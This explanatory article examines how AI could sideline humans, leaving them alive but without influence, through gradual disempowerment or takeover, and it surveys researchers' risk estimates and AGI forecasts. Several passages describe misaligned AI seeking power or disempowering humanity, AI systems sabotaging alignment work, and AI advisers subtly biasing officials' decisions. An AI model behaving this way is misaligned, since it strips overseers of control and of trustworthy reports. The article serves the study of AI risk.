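# How people without augmentation could lose their influence over world events once AI outperforms them at every task

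## What would it mean for people to survive but lose their say over events?

Sidelining is a possible future in which people survive but no longer influence events, because AI systems do the work and make the decisions that everything else depends on. Researchers usually treat it as one kind of human disempowerment, which also includes tyranny, destitution and extinction.

In such a world, AI systems manage companies and design their products, and robots staff the factories. Other AI systems run the laboratories, assess taxes, draft laws and command the drones that patrol the border. Production, research and defence would continue even if every person stopped working for a month. People still live in the same towns, shop, raise children, follow the news and vote every few years, and some still sit on boards or in cabinets. The labour share, the part of national income paid for human work,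 has fallen close to zero, so most people live on state payments or dividends. When a minister wants to change course, her AI advisers predict that it would go badly. She has no way to check their prediction, so she drops the idea.

CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, illustrates how that world could begin with an invented firm called Hammer Co. Its chief executive has known the workers' families for years and does not want to lay anyone off. Then a competitor buys Hammer Bots, which make hammers faster and for less money, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. Hammer Co. must replace its staff or go under. An army faces much the same choice if its enemy lets AI direct the battle. If the same thing happens in every firm and office, people become mere "approvers" of what machines propose. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people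 step by step and no AI system has to seize power.

### AGI and augmentation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of tasks people can do, though definitions vary in how capable the AI must be. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten mental abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, weighted equally. They leave out physical skill and specialised professional know-how, and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. An AI could score 100% and still cost more than a human clerk or be unable to do manual work.

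Sidelining usually presupposes something stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and so cheaply that human labour becomes economically obsolete. They define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human mental performance in virtually every field, whatever it costs to run. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the strong case, in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's definition excludes tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and it concerns what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Both provisos matter for sidelining, because jurors exercise power over other people and because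 a society could have such machines and still keep people in their posts.

An augmented human is a person who has greater mental abilities because of a brain implant, genetic selection or editing, or emulation, which means running as a simulated brain on a computer. Everyone else is unaugmented, including people who use AI tools all day. A lawyer with an excellent AI assistant still has the same mind, and once the assistant works better alone, she has nothing to add. The distinction matters because a few heavily augmented people might still influence events after everyone else has lost the ability to do so.

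### Three ways of losing power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales draws on older work about the nature of power to distinguish three forms of power that people might lose to AI. People could lose one form without losing the others more easily than everyday talk about "losing control" suggests.

**Domination** is subjection to illegitimate power. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other person to do things that person would not otherwise do. Such power can be harmless. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and to further their careers and wellbeing. Power plausibly becomes illegitimate when its holder can use it against the interests of the people under it, or can ignore those interests. AI systems would dominate people if they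 forced them to work, or locked up anyone who tried to build a rival system.

**Incapacitation** is the loss of the ability to build a good life by getting food and shelter, forming social ties and finding some meaning in one's days. If AI systems with boundless goals took nearly all the land, energy and materials for their own projects, people could become unable to live decently even if no machine ever told them what to do.

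**Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales does not count a world that follows the whims of one human dictator as disenfranchised, because a human still steers it. His example of pure disenfranchisement is a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-scale civilisation. People on Earth have enough to eat and take orders from nobody, but nearly everything that happens is outside their influence.

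Sidelining is disenfranchisement, and the galaxy example shows how it could occur without the other two losses. Bales notes the objection that people who can still build a flourishing civilisation have not been disempowered. He leaves the matter somewhat open, because whether the word fits depends partly on whether the situation is a bad one. Some philosophers also hold that anyone able to control others illegitimately dominates them, even without using that ability. AI systems that ran the economy and the armed forces would plausibly have that ability from the start. On this stricter view, sidelined people would nearly always be dominated too, however gently the AI systems treated them. Sidelining and domination would remain separate only if domination meant control that someone actively exercises.

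AI becoming powerful does not by itself mean that people lose anything. Bales attributes the temptation to think it does to an ambiguity in the word "power", which can mean two things: power over others, which requires that someone be dominated, and the power to get things done, which does not. A researcher who cures cancer may gain the second kind by growing rich, while patients gain it too by regaining their health. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about this second kind. To show that humans would be disempowered, the argument needs a further premise, for example that AI systems acquire their resources at people's expense, or use them to settle how civilisation develops.

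Influence over a common future looks more like a share of a fixed total than like health or wealth, because the more AI systems decide, the less remains for people to decide. People can therefore suffer relative disempowerment, in which their share of influence shrinks while their living standards hold steady or even improve. This differs from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms. The world of the powerless minister and the well-stocked shops is an extreme case of relative disempowerment.

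### Whose influence?

One objection is that most people already have no influence over world events, which is nearly true of individuals. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state-by-state forecasts to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. It was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter, and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote counted most. Many people lack even that chance, since almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours.

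The influence people would lose is mostly collective. Voters together can remove a government, workers together can stop a factory, and customers together can ruin a firm by shopping elsewhere. Power is also still spread among many countries and companies. According to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. One vote among 60 million has a tiny influence on an election, but the election matters because it decides who governs. If people were sidelined, a voter could have the same chance of swaying an election whose winner no longer controlled anything. The test is therefore whether people acting together could still change what happens, and one person feeling powerless today is not evidence that they couldn't.

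### Formal power, real power and doing the work

An institution can survive after losing its power. A bill passed by the British parliament still needs the monarch's agreement to become law, and the monarch has the right to refuse. UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes this step as a formality today. The last refusal came in 1708, when Queen Anne turned down a bill on the militia in Scotland, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*.

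The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give an account of how the two kinds of power separate. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model a boss employs a subordinate to look into possible projects. With probability E she learns enough to judge for herself, picks her favourite project and gains B. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who has found out what he needs to know with probability e and proposes the project he likes best. She could say no, but an uninformed choice of her own might turn out worse, so she approves. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well her interests fit with his. Her expected gain is therefore

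E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of informing herself.

The boss formally makes every decision, but the subordinate holds real authority when the subordinate is informed and the boss is not. If the boss is informed with probability E and the subordinate, independently, with probability e, this happens in a share (1 − E)·e of all cases. Overload and urgency both lower E, so the subordinate holds real authority more often.

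An AI could take the subordinate's place. If, for illustration, people can check 5% of decisions for themselves and the AI is always informed, then E is 0.05, e is 1, and the AI has the real say in 95% of cases. Before subtracting the effort of checking, people still get about 90% of the best possible result if α is 0.9, but 24% if α is 0.2. The organisation chart is the same in both cases, but they differ in alignment, which is how far an AI system, or an institution, does what the people it is meant to serve want. It matters who those people are, because an AI system can be well aligned with the firm that owns it and take no account of what anyone else wants.

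This is why it helps to distinguish doing the work from deciding what the work is for. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects people to do almost none of the work or the decision-making in a world of advanced AI, and welcomes this if the AI is aligned with them. He argues that people who own the wealth, hold the formal offices and have truthful AI systems to explain where their interests lie could still push for the decisions they want. Similarly, a hotel owner who retires and lets a manager run the place keeps control of her hotel as long as she can find out what he is doing and dismiss him.

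Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a similar line. Meaningful human agency, on their account, requires that people can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not have to supervise every action or understand every part of the machinery, so delegation alone is not disempowerment. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model passes this test, because she can overrule her subordinate whenever she makes the effort to inform herself. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* has examples of people who would fail it, because they still have the right to decide but using it has become ruinous or impossible. A company board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better business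 strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the AI systems behind key public services well enough to change them.

This loss of influence might be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and no realistic means of restoring it remains. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome. It may come well before anyone sees a loss of power, for example while ministers still give orders that happen to match what the machines would have done anyway.

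### Neighbouring outcomes

Public discussion often runs sidelining together with other bad futures. They differ in who ends up holding power and in who is still alive.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sidelining | AI systems, perhaps with some augmented humans | Yes, possibly in comfort |
| AI takeover | AI systems that seized power against the will of the people who held it | Uncertain: some, all or none |
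| Power concentration | A small group of humans, for example through command of AI | Most probably do, at the group's mercy |
| Extinction | No human; perhaps AI systems | No |

The rows can overlap, since a takeover is a way of losing power and could end in sidelining or extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe any future by three separate features: whether people survive, whether civilisation still works, and whether people have meaningful influence over it. The outcomes therefore don't sit on a single scale from mild to severe. After a collapse of civilisation, the survivors might be poor but in charge of whatever was left, whereas sidelined people live amid institutions that work very well without them. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential whether or not anyone dies, but only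 where the loss of influence curtails that potential. 80,000 Hours concedes that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia.

Power concentration is the hardest to distinguish from sidelining, at least for people without power. 80,000 Hours describes an invented United States in which two AI companies plan a merger that would give them 60% of the country's computing capacity for AI. The president proposes to block it. A government council, whose AI systems subtly favour one of the two firms, produces economic models that forecast collapse if the president goes ahead. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped. It makes little difference to those citizens whether a handful of executives or the AI systems themselves are in control. The difference matters under Bales's test, because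 humanity keeps its influence as long as some human being has it. If the executives were augmented, the test could not be applied until someone had decided whether they still counted as human.

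## How do researchers on catastrophic risk describe this outcome, and how likely do they think it is?

Decades before AI could do most office work, writers described futures in which people survive but no longer matter. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and as an analogy he asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. He did not expect laws to stop the process, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbade it would only let another country gain those advantages first.

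Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about dependence on machines in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 article in Wired magazine. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes he condemned but whose reasoning troubled him. In the passage, people accept more and more machine decisions because they bring better results, though nobody means to hand over power and the machines do not seize it. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also considered the case in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else becomes superfluous, which is power concentration rather than sidelining.

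The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an evolutionary route to this outcome in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a population of uploaded minds and AI systems that can copy and modify themselves. Minds that spend time on play or friendship would be outcompeted by minds that only work. Some might replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nothing conscious was left. The result could be a highly intelligent, productive civilisation with nobody in it whose welfare matters, even though no one wanted this. Bostrom thought that preventing it would require a single highest authority for the whole world, powerful enough to control evolution.

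Futures like these can count as existential catastrophes even if nobody dies. Bostrom's 2002 definition, as Sienicki and Sienicki summarise it, includes both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he lists the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, which could be a world that nobody wants but nobody can leave. Both definitions can cover a humanity that is well fed but powerless, but they don't establish whether losing influence would reduce its potential that much.

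### The six claims behind gradual disempowerment

The most developed argument that AI could sideline people without a seizure of power comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It concerns the large systems on which people depend, above all economies, states and cultures, and consists of six claims:

1. These systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
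2. People keep them aligned in two ways: through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and simply because the systems need human labour and thought in order to work.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
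5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. They may even become unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people who are no longer needed can be ignored. A general strike forces a government to negotiate because it stops the trains. If AI drives the trains, people still have the right to strike, but the government can wait. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of people's influence comes from being needed in this way, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, researchers cannot test the claim directly against history. Kulveit and colleagues note that even regimes that seized property and committed genocide relied on people,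 which left people some influence and caused the regimes to collapse if they failed to support basic needs.

The argument also depends on the premise that deliberate controls, such as voting and owning shares, are weak unless governments and companies depend on the people who use them. Otherwise, voters might keep control of governments, and shareholders of companies, without doing any work for either. The claim about harmful incentives matters less, because institutions could drift away from what people want even if AI only replaced workers and did not pursue bad rewards more effectively than they did.

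The argument also depends heavily on the last claim, that people would lose power permanently. Institutions can serve people badly for generations while people remain able to reform them, as suffrage movements show. A case for permanent powerlessness therefore requires evidence that the usual means of reform would fail too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would fail because competition removes decision-makers who refuse to hand work to AI, and because losses in one system weaken people's defences in the others. They do not estimate how likely any of these steps is.

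### Other routes to permanent disempowerment

The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a similar-sounding conclusion by a different route in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower humanity, and that companies and states will then build it because the incentives are strong and coordinated restraint is difficult. In his view, some of this AI will be misaligned with its designers' goals, since alignment is a hard technical problem and many developers will be attempting it. He argues that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with many goals, and that it will succeed.

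That final step is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. This definition makes the start of the argument harder to defend, because he has to show there that people can build an AI that powerful.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 90% per step, it is 59%. These are lower bounds on the chance of disempowerment, because humanity could also lose its power in a way the argument does not describe.

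Dung uses "permanent disempowerment" to mean that humanity can never again determine its own future, much as chimpanzees today live under conditions that humans decide. He considers extinction its most likely form, and he told a critic that he mainly has extinction or perpetual oppression in mind. People living comfortably without influence are therefore only a marginal case in his argument. His argument also requires an AI that tries to take power, while that of Kulveit and colleagues does not. If developers learned to prevent power-seeking altogether, Dung's argument would fail, but people could still lose influence through ordinary competition. The AI that Dung describes could also disempower people while they were still doing most of the work.

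In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse. This differs from the outcome considered here, in which sidelined people would live in a civilisation that continues to work.

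*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both gradual scenarios, points out that they both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is harder to defend for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society with a failing economy and political system might be unable to build the next generation of data centres. By contrast, the economy described by Kulveit and colleagues could grow throughout.

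The line that Sienicki and Sienicki draw between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment matters for anyone who wants to add up the risk. Let E be the event that at least one of the three occurs, and C the event that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment can belong to the last term because it needs no disaster. A forecaster who estimates only the chance of a disaster and the chance that humanity would recover from it in effect sets that term to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki give no number for either term. They ask for separate evidence that people hand over important decisions, that their influence shrinks as a result, and that no realistic way to restore it remains. Evidence that companies are delegating more work to AI is relevant mainly to the first of these claims.

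### What the surveys measure

No large survey has produced a separate estimate of the chance that people survive but lose their influence. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2024 results had not been published as of October 2025, and later studies still use the 2023 round for comparison. In that round, researchers estimated how likely AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

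Others have reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly adapted version to survey an audience at Harvard. Kauk (2026) put the original to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety answered a similar question with the deadline 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel of AI experts who considered a different outcome in May and June 2026, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

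| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
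| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same as the first row | 40–60% bracket | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The same as the first row | 10% | 10.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow | Not reported |

The researchers' median of 5% combines extinction with some forms of sidelining, so it doesn't estimate either one separately. A respondent who answered 5% might have expected extinction in all of those cases or in none. The word "similarly" may also lead some respondents to leave out sidelining that they consider less severe than extinction. Someone who thinks that people will probably lose all influence but live in comfort could therefore answer 5% and still think sidelining more likely than not. This means the figure sets no upper limit on how likely researchers think sidelining is.

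The median estimate was 10% for the outcome caused by losing control of advanced AI, but 5% for the outcome caused by AI advances of any kind. The medians are inconsistent, because losing control is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the first probability cannot be higher than the second. Different researchers answered the two versions of the question, but the same gap appeared in 2022, so chance doesn't explain it very well. Naming a mechanism may make the danger easier to imagine. Many of the answers are rough impressions, and a difference of five percentage points between surveys means little.

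In another part of the 2023 survey, researchers divided 100% among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, but the mean was lower, at 9%. Respondents might have placed a comfortable but powerless humanity anywhere on that scale, depending on how much they care about influence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the question about extinction and disempowerment.

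Some of the summit attendees explained what they had counted as disempowerment. One did not count a future without present-day humans if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now. Their median of 25% therefore combines probabilities of different outcomes. The attendees were also there because they work on such risks, and some had read memos on the subject before answering. Self-selection probably explains much of the Harvard audience's high figure too.

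The language models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk does not treat this as independent evidence, since the models have probably learned from published polls and expert statements. Loss of control over "rogue" AI was the main cause in 88% of the models' answers. Another 10% gave competitive pressure, a category that included companies automating human labour until society depends on AI. Gradual disempowerment fits best in that category, so even the models that gave a substantial risk mostly attributed it to something else.

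The Forecasting Research Institute's question is more precise because it is defined by a death count, but that means it doesn't cover people being sidelined. Its panel also estimated a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That forecast is directly about political power, but humans would still hold that power.

Forecasters have a practical reason to prefer outcomes defined by a death toll. A forecasting researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jhrosenberg described struggling to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Judges can settle a forecast about deaths by counting them, but for a forecast about lost influence they would have to agree on who had really made the decisions and whether people could still reverse them.

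Newer polls have not filled the gap. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could support this policy for many reasons besides assigning disempowerment a high probability.

### Estimates that separate survival from extinction

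Individual researchers often give a single probability of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that the word can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction alone at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His phrase could cover outcomes in which people survive, but it comes without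 a probability. The Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* also gives no probability for "enfeeblement", its term for a future in which people gradually cede control but survive.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, estimates extinction and permanent disempowerment separately. They put extinction at 15–30% and assign "maybe 90%" of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment, which works out to roughly 63–77%. They base these figures on an expectation, rather than a model or survey, that AI systems will be "weakly" aligned with people, about as well as people are with one another, and will end up running the future.

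*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues for such an outcome at greater length but gives no probabilities. Very advanced AI would have no practical use for people, but it could keep them alive and well with a tiny share of its resources. Even a slight concern for their welfare, perhaps picked up from human writing during training, could be enough to save them, but it would not be enough to make AI systems give up most of the reachable universe. The argument fails if AI lacks even that slight concern, or if people die during the transition, while keeping them alive still takes substantial resources.

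The LessWrong figure also depends on an unusually demanding test of power, which is whether individual humans end up with at least a star each or equivalent computing capacity. Humans would fail this test even if they governed the whole solar system on their own. They would also be disenfranchised in Bales's sense if AI ran everything beyond it, but probably few survey respondents had that standard in mind.

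Another participant in the same exchange put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and did not expect people to lose power to AI without one. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about 25% of takeovers would lead to human extinction, and that a takeover would on average kill half of the people alive at the time. If both estimates are right, the chance of extinction through takeover is about 10%, and the chance that some people survive a takeover but lose power is about 30%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

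*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses past events that a takeover by superhuman AI might resemble to set starting probabilities. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of human extinction, and existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, fell between the two. These estimates depend heavily on which events are chosen for comparison, and Freitas Groff describes the exercise as rough and full of subjective judgments.

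Others doubt that people would survive long after losing power. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* also calls disempowerment the baseline, even if developers solve alignment, but considers humans unlikely to survive for long. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which people first become economically and politically irrelevant and later starve. One of Kulveit's co-authors, in comments published in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity is completely disempowered and goes extinct. On this view, disempowerment is a stage on the way to extinction, so forecasts need to specify a date to distinguish the two.

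Tom Davidson's estimate is much lower, but it covers only scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is technically solved. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Someone who put the chance of those dangers at 20% would therefore put the chance of these scenarios at 2%. The factor of ten is an intuition he formed after a couple of days on the subject. He argues that the last people to lose power would be the leaders of a few states and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they could have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and there would be few enough of them to agree on a way out.

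The estimates of 2% and 63–77% differ partly because only one assumes that alignment is solved. The LessWrong estimate assumes AI that is only partly aligned with people, and Davidson finds gradual disempowerment more plausible in that case. But he doubts that partial alignment would last, because he expects companies to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Systems that were aligned well enough would help correct the remaining faults, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work and then seek power openly. Davidson also allows that AI systems might neither help nor sabotage, and that the faults might persist for years. He thinks the theory of gradual disempowerment is most useful in that case.

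## What threshold would AI have to cross, and how close is it?

Most of these estimates assume that AI will learn to do the work that now requires people. The strong standard of doing every task better and more cheaply combines several tests, which AI could pass at different times. AI may do a job better than a person but cost more, or do it worse but so quickly and cheaply that customers accept it. It may master office work long before it can repair a roof. A law or an employer may also reserve a job for a person even if AI could do it well.

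In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than any human. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes a June interview in which he explains his mistake. Paying a radiologist to read a scan is a significant part of its cost, so when AI helped radiologists read faster, scans became cheaper and hospitals did more of them. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans.

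He still thinks that AI is taking over the reading of scans, and says that US regulators have approved about a hundred systems that do this. Suppose one of them read every scan more accurately than any radiologist, in seconds and for a few cents. It would pass the tests of quality, speed and cost for that one task. But it could not guide a biopsy needle, or issue a diagnosis in a hospital where a doctor must sign every one.

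People could lose their influence before AI outperforms them at every task, because some kinds of work affect events much more than others. An AI that planned a country's research, budget and defence would shape its future even if nurses and plumbers still did their jobs better than any robot. Speed alone might sometimes give an AI this influence. If it makes a thousand decisions in the time a person needs to check one, it has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, or effective control, over nearly all of them.

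Even after AI passes the tests of quality and cost, people could also keep their influence by refusing to let it do the work. Even if no one refuses, adoption takes time. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He sees a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

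### The point of no return

Permission protects people only while they can still withdraw it. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, which he defined as when people working to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. This could happen years before AI visibly holds power, and also before the milestones that forecasters usually watch, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of world output within four years. For example, someone who trains for ten years to work on AI safety will be too late if the outcome is settled after five, even if AI takes power only after fifteen.

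Kokotajlo described several ways people could lose their influence over world events. A developer might be close to deploying a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align with human wishes, while rivals are so close behind that stopping one developer would achieve little. Narrower AI systems might spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, until economic and political pressure prevents anyone from changing course. Persuasion tools might divide the public into such hostile camps that serious discussion of AI risk becomes impossible. Only the first requires an AI that outperforms people at every task. An AI that was very good at persuasion could cause the third while people still did most jobs better.

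A single date is probably too precise. Kokotajlo allowed that influence might not vanish in one day, and if it fades over decades, the date depends on how little influence counts as none. People would also struggle to recognise the point of no return at the time, because they can only find out whether they can still change course by trying. Forecasts of AI capabilities therefore give limited information about when that point will come. It could come well before AI can do every task, or never, if people keep control of machines that outperform them.

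### What forecasters expect, and how they have erred

The best-known forecasts come from the AI Impacts surveys. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first.

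Slow adoption should not explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what is feasible. Wording clearly affects the answers, since researchers gave later dates when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year it would reach a given probability. A plausible explanation for the rest is that people picture different things when they think of "tasks" and "occupations". Hinton pictured one task and expected radiologists to be gone in five years. If he had pictured a radiologist's whole working week, he might have named a much later date. The years by which researchers saw a 10% chance were also much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

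AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The dates for a 50% chance had moved to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%. The organization could not fully explain the remaining 56-year gap between the two dates. It also thought its sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts recruits.

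AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses earlier survey answers and recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range. This gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single year, but this one combines answers that contradict each other, and nobody has resolved the contradiction.

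AI has also tended to progress faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one within two years of the survey.

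Todd was wrong partly because he expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model improves steadily, its score may double from 2% to 4% in one period and from 10% to 20% in a later one, so small early gains can be followed by much larger ones.

Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss among the benchmarks it checked was 20 percentage points, again an underestimate of progress. Todd notes that forecasters were also mostly right to expect little effect on output and employment by now. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI were correct, but that this makes the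 lack of disruptive change more puzzling. Forecasts of sidelining should therefore probably assume earlier dates for what AI can do, but the record gives much less reason to assume earlier dates for what society will let it do.

Newer forecasts give earlier dates for AGI. A leading 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power AGI might need with the amount companies could afford, and centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

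In a survey reported in April 2026, economists, AI specialists and superforecasters gave about a 14% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, according to Channel 24's *Переобулись*. In that scenario, AI does years of research in days and performs as well as the chief executive of a large company. They gave about a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI can carry out complex projects under human supervision. Even the rapid scenario, as described, concerns mental work, so it would not by itself meet the strong standard.

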